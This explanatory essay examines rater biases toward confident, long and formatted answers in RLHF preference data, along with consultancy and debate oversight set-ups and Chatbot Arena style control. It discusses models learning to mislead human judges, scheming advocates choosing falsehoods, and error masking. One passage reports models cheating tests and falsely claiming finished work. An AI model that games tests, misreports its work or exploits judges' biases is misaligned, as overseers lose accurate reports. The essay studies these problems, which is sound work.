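# Rater biases toward confident, long and formatted answers, and whether a persuasive AI learns to exploit them

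## How preference labels train a model, and what a single advocate is

People who compare AI answers tend to favour those that sound confident, run long and look well organised, partly regardless of whether they are true. These tendencies are called rater biases. They matter because developers use such comparisons to train language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model trained to win comparisons could learn whatever habits win them, including ones unrelated to being right. Researchers can use theory, surveys of preference data, and experiments on people and models to study whether this happens, and whether it happens most readily to a model whose whole task is to convince a judge.

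Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses people's comparisons between answers to train a model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps, which OpenAI's InstructGPT model established in 2022. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Next they collect people's preferences between answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then they adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. By 2026 this was only one part of the late stage of training. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly handles style and the tastes that nobody has managed to write down as a rule.

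### From a rater's choice to a changed model

Suppose someone asks for the boiling point of ethanol at normal pressure, and a rater compares two answers. Answer A is "Probably about 78 °C, but I'm not sure." Answer B is "Ethanol boils at 82 °C," followed by four bullet points about hydrogen bonds and distillation. Answer A is right, and 82 °C is roughly the boiling point of isopropyl alcohol, a similar alcohol. The rater has only a few minutes and doesn't know much chemistry, so they pick B.

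That choice is a preference label. Rating screens often offer finer grades, from "A much better" to "B much better", but training tends not to use them. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, reduced each judgment to a win or loss before training the reward model. The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice, so nobody can tell from it alone whether B won on its figure, its bullet points or its tone. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, points out that scores and rankings lose detail about what is wrong with an answer, which a written comment would keep.

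An answer labeled "chosen" is only the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong. For some requests correctness doesn't apply, as in Lambert's example of a pair of poems about an optimistic goldfish.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula links these numbers to people's choices:

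P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap between the scores moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 3 has meaning only relative to other scores.

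Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices more likely, by reducing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) on each pair. Suppose the reward model gives A 1.2 and B 0.4 early in training. The predicted chance that a rater picks B is then σ(−0.8), about 0.31, and since the rater picked B, the loss on this pair is 1.17. Training then raises B's score and lowers A's, and the scores of similar answers move with them. After thousands of labels, many from raters who also liked a brisk tone and bullet points, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.0. The predicted chance that a rater picks B is now σ(0.5), about 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. The reward model has become a better predictor of raters but a worse guide to the boiling point of ethanol.

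The formula has no term for truth. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains, the score r stands for whatever criterion the annotator uses. It reflects accuracy if raters judge by accuracy, but it also reflects tone if they judge partly by tone.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the rater. The assistant, which researchers call the policy in this role, writes several answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy maximises its score minus β times the drift. They do this because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for people, and a policy optimised too strongly for its scores produces answers that score well but that people dislike. *Bridging the Gap* discusses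 this failure as overoptimisation.

The penalty reduces the effect of the scores but doesn't remove it. At the exact optimum of that objective, the odds of writing B rather than A equal the starting odds times e^((r(B) − r(A))/β). With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, the trained model would write B in more than 99% of the cases where it wrote either one, although raters favoured B only 62 times in 100. Real training runs generally stop short of the optimum, but they can still turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong tendency in the model.

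Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs, so the labels matter just as much. Developers get labels from other language models as well as from people, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. He knows of no open model released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders mostly study these biases on public datasets.

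### Three rewards that can come apart

The ethanol case involves three yardsticks, which are easy to mix up. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give each its own symbol:

- R* is what the developers truly want. Here that is the correct temperature.
- R^human is what raters approve under working conditions, with limited time and knowledge.
- R^train is the score that the training algorithm uses, normally the reward model's prediction of R^human.

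One of their tasks, in which a model writes short programs, shows how much the three differ. R* required a program to pass every unit test for its problem, 34 on average. Raters had ten minutes per program, and a pilot study showed that they relied on a few simple tests of their own, an average of 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore set R^train to 1 whenever a program passed the two simplest tests. This crude proxy correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as raters correlated with one another (0.63). Actual correctness was a worse predictor of the verdicts than the proxy, with a correlation of 0.49.

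The gap between R^train and R^human comes from quirks of the proxy, which people can usually spot. For example, a summariser trained on a word-overlap score once produced barely readable text. The gap between R^human and R* comes from mistakes that people miss. Wen and colleagues consider this second gap more harmful, because people don't reject a bad answer that looks good. They also think it is harder to exploit, because the policy is trained on R^train rather than R^human, so a weakness in the raters raises the policy's reward only if R^train shares it. The natural measure of the harm is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as correct, and their human study tracked it before and after RLHF.

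### One advocate or two

Researchers who study how people could supervise more capable AI systems often reduce the problem to an argument before a judge. The judge is the person, reward model or other language model whose verdict sets the reward or settles the question. An advocate is a model rewarded for convincing the judge that its answer is right. The main set-ups differ in who picks the answer and whether anyone argues against it.

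| Set-up | Who chooses the answer | Who speaks | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Chance: the advocate gets the wrong answer half the time | One advocate, whom the judge may question | The judge's belief in the assigned answer |
| Open consultancy | The advocate | One advocate | The judge's belief in the chosen answer |
| Debate | The organisers, who assign opposing answers | Two advocates | The judge's verdict for one side over the other |
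| Open debate | One advocate; the other must take the opposite side | Two advocates | The same verdict |

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate, which Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues defend assigning the consultant's side by coin flip as a simulated worst case of RLHF, where human feedback doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The coin flip also has a practical use, because if an advocate picks its own side and is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by always agreeing, and we learn little about whether the arguments helped.

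That second reason comes from a reply to *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), which proposed letting the advocate choose which side to argue. After the advocate writes its justification, the judge estimates the probability that the chosen side is correct, and that estimate is the advocate's only reward. The advocate therefore does best by choosing the side it can argue more convincingly, which is the true side only when the truth is easier to argue for.

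Roger expects that to hold for most questions. Another commenter on his post saw no reason to assume it when the judge is a non-expert who hears only one side, since a fluent writer can argue equally plausibly that √3 is rational or that it is irrational. In consultancy the judge might accept either case, so their convincingness can add up to more than 1. In debate the judge gives a single verdict between the two sides, so any gain for one is a loss for the other.

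Open consultancy is the closest of these arrangements to ordinary use, because a person deciding whether to trust a chatbot hears only the chatbot, which also picked the answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) puts human participants in this position, with and without extra help, and Roger argues that RLHF itself is nearly the same arrangement.

Much of the evidence on consultancy and debate comes from models that were never trained for either role. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, prompted existing models to play the parts. A prompted advocate is told to persuade, but it has not learned from a judge's verdicts which tactics work.

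### When a liking for length or confidence is an error

It is reasonable to prefer a longer answer because it contains more. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people typically rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one, and sometimes ask for detail outright. It leaves open whether people's real preferences are independent of length. Assuming that they are can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two techniques for removing length bias from reward models that weakened the link between length and reward, but also made the models worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

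Annotators may associate long answers with good ones without noticing it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how a reward model trained on their labels learns this association and wrongly rewards length itself, including padding.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) make this measurable in *One Bias After Another*. They require only that length not affect the reward once correctness is fixed. For each of a set of school maths problems, they generated a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). A sound reward model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, padded or not. All five reward models in the study failed, and several of the newer ones unexpectedly marked the padded answers down. The test suits school maths because the result is right or wrong and padding adds nothing. On an open-ended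 question, the extra 300 words may be the useful part, and then there is no clear line between a taste for longer answers and a mistake.

Confidence is trickier, because how sure a speaker sounds can carry real information. If speakers hedge (say "probably", or "I'm not sure") when they are likely to be wrong, and speak plainly when they are likely to be right, they are well calibrated, and a listener does well to lean towards the plain speaker. Fein and colleagues propose this order of reward, from highest to lowest, for a reward model that is competent at the task:

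1. a correct answer, stated plainly
2. the same correct answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer, stated plainly

So in this ranking, assertiveness should raise the score of a right answer and lower the score of a wrong one. All five reward models departed from this order on wrong answers, scoring unhedged ones above hedged ones.

A judge can apply this order only when it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The rater in the ethanol case couldn't, and so rewarded answer B for stating a false figure plainly. Relying on tone was reasonable, provided the speaker's tone reflected what the speaker knew.

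### Three tests for an exploitable bias

A bias gives an advocate something to exploit only if it passes three tests.

1. **The feature moves the verdict.** Judges choose differently when the tone, length or layout changes. Longer answers do turn up unusually often among the "chosen" ones in preference datasets, as *Reward Bias Substitution* notes, but that alone can't settle the matter, since the longer answers may also have been the better ones.
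2. **It does so independently of truth.** Wrong answers have to gain from the feature too. If bullet points helped only correct answers, they would be an aid to judges, and an advocate with a false claim to defend would get nothing from them. Testing this takes an answer key, or pairs of answers with the same content in different dress.
3. **Training can find it.** The weakness has to show up in R^train, where the algorithm can act on it. The policy must also produce the feature often enough for the algorithm to reinforce it, and the penalty for drift must not cancel the gain.

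Only an experiment that trains a model can carry out the third test directly. Tone, length and layout seem easy for training to find, since any current model can already write a firm sentence or a bulleted list. A trick that exploits one rater's particular blind spot might never come up in training.

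## What a single advocate gains from a judge who responds to style

If an assertive tone raises a judge's approval of an answer, the harm depends on which answers benefit. The tone may earn a style bonus, which is extra approval for correct and wrong answers alike. It may also cause error masking, where the judge notices fewer mistakes, which helps only wrong answers. If it does both, the rise in approval for correct answers measures the bonus, and any additional rise for wrong answers measures the masking.

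A hypothetical judge approves 90% of an advocate's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones when the advocate writes plainly. If the advocate switches to an assertive style and the judge merely likes the tone, both rates might rise by five percentage points. If the tone instead discourages the judge from checking, the judge might still approve 90% of the correct answers but also approve 70% of the wrong ones.

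| Style and judge | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Assertive, judge likes the tone (style bonus) | 95% | 45% | 50 points |
| Assertive, judge checks less (error masking) | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

If the judge adds five points for an assertive tone whatever the answer, the advocate does best by being assertive about everything. Readers then can't learn anything from how sure an answer sounds. But being right is still worth 50 points, so the bonus by itself gives the advocate no reason to prefer a falsehood. Similarly, if the judge favors long answers equally whether they are right or wrong, the advocate pads its answers, which wastes readers' time but doesn't make the answers less true.

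This holds only if true answers can take on the style as easily as false ones. The ethanol rater compared a hedged true answer with a flatly stated false one, so only the false answer got the style bonus. With formatting, a trained advocate can usually avoid this by adding bullet points to the true answer too. A confident tone is harder to match, because an advocate that is unsure of a true answer can't state it flatly without misrepresenting how much it knows.

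Whether a style bonus is equal for right and wrong answers also depends on the scale. If we convert the judge's approval rates into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula and add 1.25 to the score of every assertive answer, approval of wrong answers rises from 40% to 70%. Approval of correct answers rises only from 90% to 97%, because it was already close to 100%. The score gap between right and wrong answers stays the same, but the approval gap shrinks from 50 points to 27. A policy that maximises the raw score therefore gains as much from being right as before, while an advocate whose reward is the judge's probability of approval gains less. In the error-masking row of the table, the gap shrinks on both scales.

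### When finding the truth stops paying

Even the judge who checks less approves correct answers more often than wrong ones (90% against 70%), so an advocate that already knows the correct answer does best to give it. That may no longer be true when finding the answer takes effort.

Suppose the advocate scores 1 if the judge approves its answer and 0 if not. Searching for the truth subtracts c from that score, and an advocate that doesn't search gives a wrong answer. Searching then scores 0.9 − c on average. Not searching scores 0.4 in plain style, so searching is worthwhile for c up to 0.5. With the assertive style and a judge who checks less, not searching scores 0.7, so the advocate stops searching when c is above 0.2.

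For example, if searching takes 0.3 in effort, an advocate limited to plain style would search, because searching nets 0.6 and bluffing nets 0.4. Given the assertive style, it would bluff, because bluffing would then net 0.7 and searching still 0.6. Its approval rate would fall from 90% to 70%, but it would save more in effort than it lost in approval. Searching is even less attractive if the advocate sometimes guesses right without it. If it does so half the time, the two limits halve, to 0.25 and 0.1.

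For a language model, the penalty for drifting from the starting model can act as the cost. Suppose the starting model gets a hard question right 10% of the time, the reward is the approval rate, and β is 0.1. In plain style, being right raises the approval rate by 0.5, so the odds of a correct answer rise about 148-fold, as the odds of answer B did in the ethanol example, and the trained model is right 94% of the time at the optimum. If the model always writes assertively and the judge checks less, being right raises the approval rate by only 0.2. The odds then rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the model is right only 45% of the time, even though the judge still approves correct answers more often than wrong ones.

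### What a penalty on hedges does

Penalising hedges does a different kind of damage. Setting error masking aside, suppose that including "probably" or "I'm not sure" lowers an answer's chance of approval by 15 percentage points, whether the answer is true or false. An honest advocate that is 70% sure of its answer has a 75% chance of approval (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) if it states the answer plainly, but only 60% if it adds a truthful hedge.

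Dropping the hedge doesn't change the answer, so the penalty for hedging doesn't directly reduce accuracy, but the judge loses the warning. An advocate that is 99% sure now writes the same plain statement as one that is 70% sure. If the two cases are equally common, plain statements are right about 85% of the time, and the judge can't tell which ones to check more closely. Error masking increases the incentive to drop the hedge. If wrong answers in an assertive tone win approval 70% of the time, dropping it raises the honest advocate's chance of approval from 60% to 84%.

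A reward can favour honest confidence if somebody knows the right answer. For example, the advocate can state the probability that its answer is correct and receive a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An advocate that is 70% sure receives 0.79 on average if it says 70%, but only 0.70 if it claims certainty. However, a judge who needs an advocate's help with a hard question doesn't know the right answer, so can't calculate this reward.

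Checking the answer later doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Backus and Little (2018) model an expert who wants to look competent. Incompetent experts are less likely to have the answer, so experts who admit uncertainty hurt their reputation. In their model, fact-checking alone never gets an expert to say "I don't know", even though the expert suffers for being wrong. The results are more hopeful when the model explicitly accounts for how difficult the problem is.

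Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) reach a related result in *Reputational cheap talk*. Cheap talk is economists' term for messages that take no money or effort to send, such as "I'm certain." In their model, the listener judges the expert by comparing the report with what happened, but the expert still typically has reason to depart from the truth and can credibly pass on only part of what they know. Both results come from mathematical models of people protecting a reputation, so they don't show what a language model will do. They do show that finding out who was right isn't enough to keep an expert honest, because the listener must also reward the expert for having expressed the right amount of doubt.

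### Why listeners trust a confident speaker

Raters who mark down hedges are applying a rule that often works. Thomas and McFadyen introduced it in 1995 as the confidence heuristic. Their mathematical model assumes that speakers sound confident in proportion to how much they know, and that listeners find confident speakers more persuasive. If both people want the same outcome, the better-informed one then persuades the other, and they make the best joint choice. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) restates and tests this model.

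In the paper's example, two friends are choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and much preferred one of them, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava speaks more firmly, so Ben goes along with her without needing to hear her reasons, and they both get a better dinner.

In their first experiment, Pulford and colleagues asked 56 students, working in pairs, to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that their partner couldn't see, and on the main trials one likeness was good and the other poor. The partners could talk, and their earnings depended on both their choices. They agreed on the right face in 61% of these trials. Two later experiments used an easier task with only two options, judging the size of simple shapes, and pairs made the best joint choice about 85% of the time. The heuristic worked about as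 well over instant messaging as face to face, so people seem able to convey the signal through words alone.

In the third experiment, people with strong evidence were the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials, against 27% for those with weak evidence. Those who suggested an answer first tended to be more persuasive, and the correlation was about the same with strong evidence (0.40) as with weak (0.43). So the cue seems to have worked on listeners regardless of how strong the speaker's evidence was. It usually led them to the right answer because people with weak evidence seldom went first, and they had no reason to, since a successful bluff would have cost both partners money.

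The heuristic sometimes failed even here. Participants who scored high on dominance and low on openness were more persuasive than others when their evidence was weak.

### When the speaker profits from being believed

The confidence heuristic applies to people with common interests. Pulford and colleagues contrast Ava with a used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for at least five more years. The dealer may well know more than the customer but has an obvious reason to sound sure whether or not the promise is true, so the customer is unlikely to be persuaded.

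Confidence can still be informative when interests differ, if bluffers are caught and penalized. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants heard from two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible, so the error did more damage to the confident witness's credibility.

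Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) conclude in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* that people presume confidence indicates accuracy when they have nothing else to go on. Once they see how well a witness's confidence matches the facts, they go by that match instead. But in Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident, who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the more confident an adviser was, the more they thought the adviser knew.

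In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suspected that these studies differed in how easily participants could check the advice. They asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, offered a guess with a stated confidence averaging either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after each guess. Confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who had been wrong received low credibility ratings.

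In a second study, Sah and colleagues made feedback unavailable or costly. Confident advisers were now influential whether or not they were accurate. Participants could sometimes buy data on an adviser's past performance, but they were less interested in doing so when the adviser was more confident. This suggests that an assertive tone could mask errors by discouraging people from looking for them, as well as by making an answer more appealing.

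Labelling preference data is more like the second study than the first. The ethanol rater never learned the real boiling point, so the author of the brisk, false answer wasn't penalized for it. An advocate rewarded for convincing the judge is also more like the car dealer than like Ava. Sah and colleagues note that many professional advisers are in this position too, because they earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

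In economic theory, a speaker who always has the same reason to exaggerate can still give a judge useful information. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, study an expert whose preferences don't depend on the truth. When the subject has several parts, this expert can make credible comparisons, because praising one part more means praising another less. A judge may therefore learn nothing from an advocate's "I'm sure" but something from "I'm surer of the date than of the place." This requires the judge to recognize the speaker's incentives and discount the exaggeration. We can only learn whether raters do that with a chatbot from experiments that vary how confident an answer sounds.

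### How close RLHF comes to open consultancy

In an appendix to *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger argues that the RLHF used to teach models to follow instructions is nearly the same as open consultancy, because for most questions that call for a justification, scoring highly with a reward model is close to convincing it.

He gives two differences. Reward models usually score more than how convincing an answer is. They also learn from true answers to the kinds of questions that come up in training, during either pre-training or fine-tuning, and may have memorised some of those answers.

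Answers that a reward model memorised in training can partly offset a rater's mistakes. If the boiling point of ethanol appeared many times in its training text, the model might score the correct answer above a wrong one even when the rater preferred the wrong one. Memorisation would not help on a question that nobody has settled, and Roger notes that researchers want better oversight for this kind of question. Reward models also score things other than correctness, which lets developers reward good behaviour but could also lead the models to favour bullet points.

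Open consultancy is reliable only when the advocate can make a more convincing case for the truth than for the falsehood. Roger argues that on such questions, training pushes even a scheming model (one that secretly pursues its own goal) towards the truth, because training rewards only how convincing the model is.

The invented judge who checks less satisfies this condition on average, with 0.9 for the truth and 0.7 for the falsehood, but the condition may fail on individual questions. Suppose the truth's advantage follows a bell curve across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the average advantage is 0.5, the falsehood is easier to argue on about 2% of questions. If error masking cuts the average to 0.2, it is easier on about 21%. An advocate that could spot those questions would argue the wrong side on all of them, even if finding the truth took no effort.

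#### Random mistakes and predictable ones

How much this matters depends on whether the advocate can tell those questions apart. In one of Roger's toy models, the truth is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's large random errors outweigh that difference on any single question. Debate then gets the right answer only about half the time, because each verdict depends on which side the errors happen to favor. A single advocate that can't predict the errors does best by arguing for the truth every time. Roger admits that his assumptions are somewhat unrealistic, including the one that seeing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is.

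In another toy model, the judge reads only Spanish, and the advocate supports its answer with quotations in many languages. A Spanish quotation for the correct side makes the judge certain, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. The advocate doesn't know why some quotations fail to convince the judge, so it always argues for the truth in case the judge can understand the quotation.

Both models protect the truth by keeping the advocate from knowing the judge's weak points. But rater biases are regular enough for training to find. Occasionally misreading a figure adds noise that averages out over thousands of labels, while reliably checking less when an answer sounds firm creates a pattern that training can pick up. Roger expected the models of the time to be fairly bad at predicting, without specific training, when the wrong answer would be easier to argue. This is less reassuring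 for an advocate trained on a judge's verdicts, because it could learn the pattern from them.

In 2024, Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages, and a 50% chance that it would do so on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, if the advocate reasoned before choosing its side. He based part of his case on experiments by Khan and colleagues from the same year. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, chose the consultant's answer much more often when that answer was correct. When the researchers made consultants more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the best, the gap in win rates between correct and incorrect consultants narrowed. Roger expected the gap to widen in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of winning, which he considers the natural scale for rewarding persuasion.

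As an AI gets better at persuading, the advantage of true answers over false ones can shrink in percentage points while growing in log-odds. If practice raises the win rate from 90% to 99% for true answers and from 60% to 90% for false ones, the gap falls from 30 points to 9 but grows from about 1.8 to 2.4 in log-odds. Whether greater persuasive skill weakens the incentive to be right therefore depends partly on which scale the developers use for the reward.

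#### Objections and replies

A commenter who had worked on consultancy and debate experiments argued that none of this is specific to having one advocate. A model trained by winning debates should also learn to choose the answer most likely to win, and could reason before choosing, so the fair comparison is with open debate. Roger agreed that using debate as a reward signal brings the benefits of open consultancy. The commenter also warned that if an advocate picks its own side and is right most of the time, judges may stop paying attention and defer to it.

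Deference also causes problems during training. Roger points out that a judge who learned to trust the advocate completely would give it full marks every time, so the advocate would have nothing to learn from. He proposes that the judge score each argument as if a coin flip had decided which side the advocate argued. This means the judge must ignore the advocate's good record, even though that record would be sensible evidence for anyone who just wanted the answer.

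The commenter who raised the √3 example objected to the condition itself. How convincing an argument is depends on the judge and the set-up, so the same argument may persuade on its own and fail next to a rebuttal. When the falsehood is more convincing, ordinary consultancy is safer than open consultancy, because a coin flip assigns the advocate the wrong side only half the time, while a scheming advocate free to choose would always pick it.

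Roger conceded that he might have overstated the advantage over ordinary consultancy, and that open consultancy will likely work less well than debate for very capable AIs. He thinks when that starts to matter is an empirical question. He also replied that we should be able to identify the questions on which a judge has no useful signal, and avoid relying on the advocate's choice for those questions.

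That reply works better for ignorance than for bias. Someone who knows no chemistry can recognise this and decline to judge, but someone who skips checking because an answer sounds confident believes they have evidence that the answer is right, and notices nothing wrong. Roger's own list of ways open consultancy can fail includes AIs so persuasive that they argue equally well for right and wrong answers. If the judge is biased enough, a much less persuasive AI could produce the same result.

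### Where the remaining errors gather

An advocate can mislead its judge without having a hidden goal. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue this about AI systems that do safety research, assuming that the systems aren't trying to sabotage anything. They worry about tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a set of experiments reveals about a future model. Human feedback trains a system to look right to its reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

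In another invented example, a model makes 100 errors. Half are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other half are subtle, and reviewers catch 10%. Training then eliminates each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, leaving 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. The model now makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only 18% of them, down from 50%, although their skill hasn't changed.

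In this example, the share of errors that the judge accepts rises from 50% to 82% without the model learning to present them more persuasively. The false positive rate can therefore rise after training either because the model has learned to make its mistakes more convincing or because it has stopped making the obvious ones. The second can accompany a real improvement in accuracy, so we need to look at accuracy and the false positive rate together.

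Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure it. They do cite figures showing that recent models often go wrong on hard tasks. When coding tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the work in 29% of samples. These figures show that the errors are common but give little evidence about whether training has made them harder to see, and Bowkis and colleagues note that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

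Their argument also applies beyond tone, length and layout, to any property that makes a mistake harder to notice, such as a dependence on specialist knowledge that the reviewer lacks. Stylistic features are the easiest to use because a model can apply them to any answer on any subject.

In most fields, later work eventually exposes mistakes that reviewers missed, as it did when physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in safety research this correction may come too late, because an overconfident assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Asking more AI systems may not help much if they were trained against the same reward model, because they inherit the same biases and can all agree on the same mistake.

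## What preference datasets and public votes show

Several organisations have published large sets of preference labels, so researchers can check what the winning answers have in common. They usually use a regression, which estimates how much each feature raises an answer's chance of winning while holding the other measured features fixed.

The best-known votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and pick a winner. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the go-to leaderboard for ranking AI systems, so developers have a reason to tune models for its voters.

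### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The Arena ranks models by using the Bradley–Terry formula to give each one a single strength, s, instead of scoring each answer separately. The chance that the left-hand model wins is σ(s_left − s_right), and the operators choose the strengths that best fit all the votes. A model that wins by writing long, neatly formatted answers can therefore get the same strength as one that wins by being right.

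In August 2024 the operators tried to separate the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group behind the site, explains the method, which they call style control:

1. Count the tokens (word pieces), headers, bold passages and lists in each answer.
2. For each count, divide the difference between the two answers by their sum. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.
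3. Put the four results on a common scale.
4. Fit the votes again, with the left-hand model's chance of winning now equal to σ(s_left − s_right + γ₁·length + γ₂·headers + γ₃·bold + γ₄·lists).

Each γ measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning, and the strengths now compare the models as if their answers had the same style. Because each model keeps its own strength, the length coefficient depends on whether a model does better than usual against an opponent when its answer is longer than usual for that matchup, not just on whether strong models write more.

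| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins about 56% of the time when the models are equally strong. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins about 51% of the time. If length differences follow a bell curve, the longer answer wins about 55% of all matches between equally strong models.

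The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression controls for length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists could instead be a preference for length.

The ranking changed noticeably. LMSYS had opened its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, was doing so well.

| Model (2024) | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
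|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Formatting affected these ranks more than its small coefficients suggest. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th overall when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone. This may be because models differ more consistently in formatting than in length.

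Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added controls for emoji counts and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, because newer models had begun to sound more expressive. LMArena, as the site was by then called, has logged each change of method in a public changelog since September 2025. Because of these changes, ranks from different periods may rest on different controls. According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), Scale AI's competing platform adjusts its rankings for length, formatting and how long each answer took to load.

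### Truthfulness, tone and agreement in Anthropic's data

A program can't measure confidence or truth as easily as it can count headers, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge these qualities in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a set of comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, and used only pairs where crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer. For each pair, GPT-4 decided which answer was more truthful, more authoritative, more polite and so on for 23 features, or called the pair a tie.

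A regression on these 23 judgments predicted 71.3% of the crowd workers' choices in pairs set aside for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. So a short list of describable qualities predicted the choices about as well as a large reward model, although the list included relevance and truthfulness as well as style.

No single feature moved the predicted chance of winning more than about six percentage points from 50%. Agreement with the user's beliefs raised it most, followed by an authoritative tone, empathy, relevance and then truthfulness, with small gaps between each feature and the next. When Sharma and colleagues left out parts of the data or one feature at a time, agreement stayed near the top, but an authoritative tone sometimes ranked above it.

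Taken at face value, this means that crowd workers leaned towards the more assertive of two answers that GPT-4 rated equally truthful. That nearly meets the second test for an exploitable bias. However, the question given to GPT-4 described authoritative answers as confident, commanding or forceful, and added that they may lack nuance, so it mixed tone with content. The 23 features also didn't include length. If assertive answers tended to be longer, some of the apparent preference for an assertive tone may have been a preference for length.

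GPT-4 also had no answer key when it judged truthfulness. Sharma and colleagues checked its labels by hand and found that it did well, and Claude 2's labels gave similar results. But even random errors in the truthfulness labels can make tone look influential when it isn't.

Suppose that raters ignore tone and pick the truer answer 60% of the time. The truer answer is also the more assertive one in 70% of pairs, and GPT-4 identifies the truer answer 75% of the time. Raters then agree with GPT-4 57.5% of the time when it chooses the more assertive answer, but only about 51% of the time when it chooses the less assertive one, because GPT-4 is wrong more often in those pairs. A regression would attribute this difference to tone, even though the raters ignored tone.

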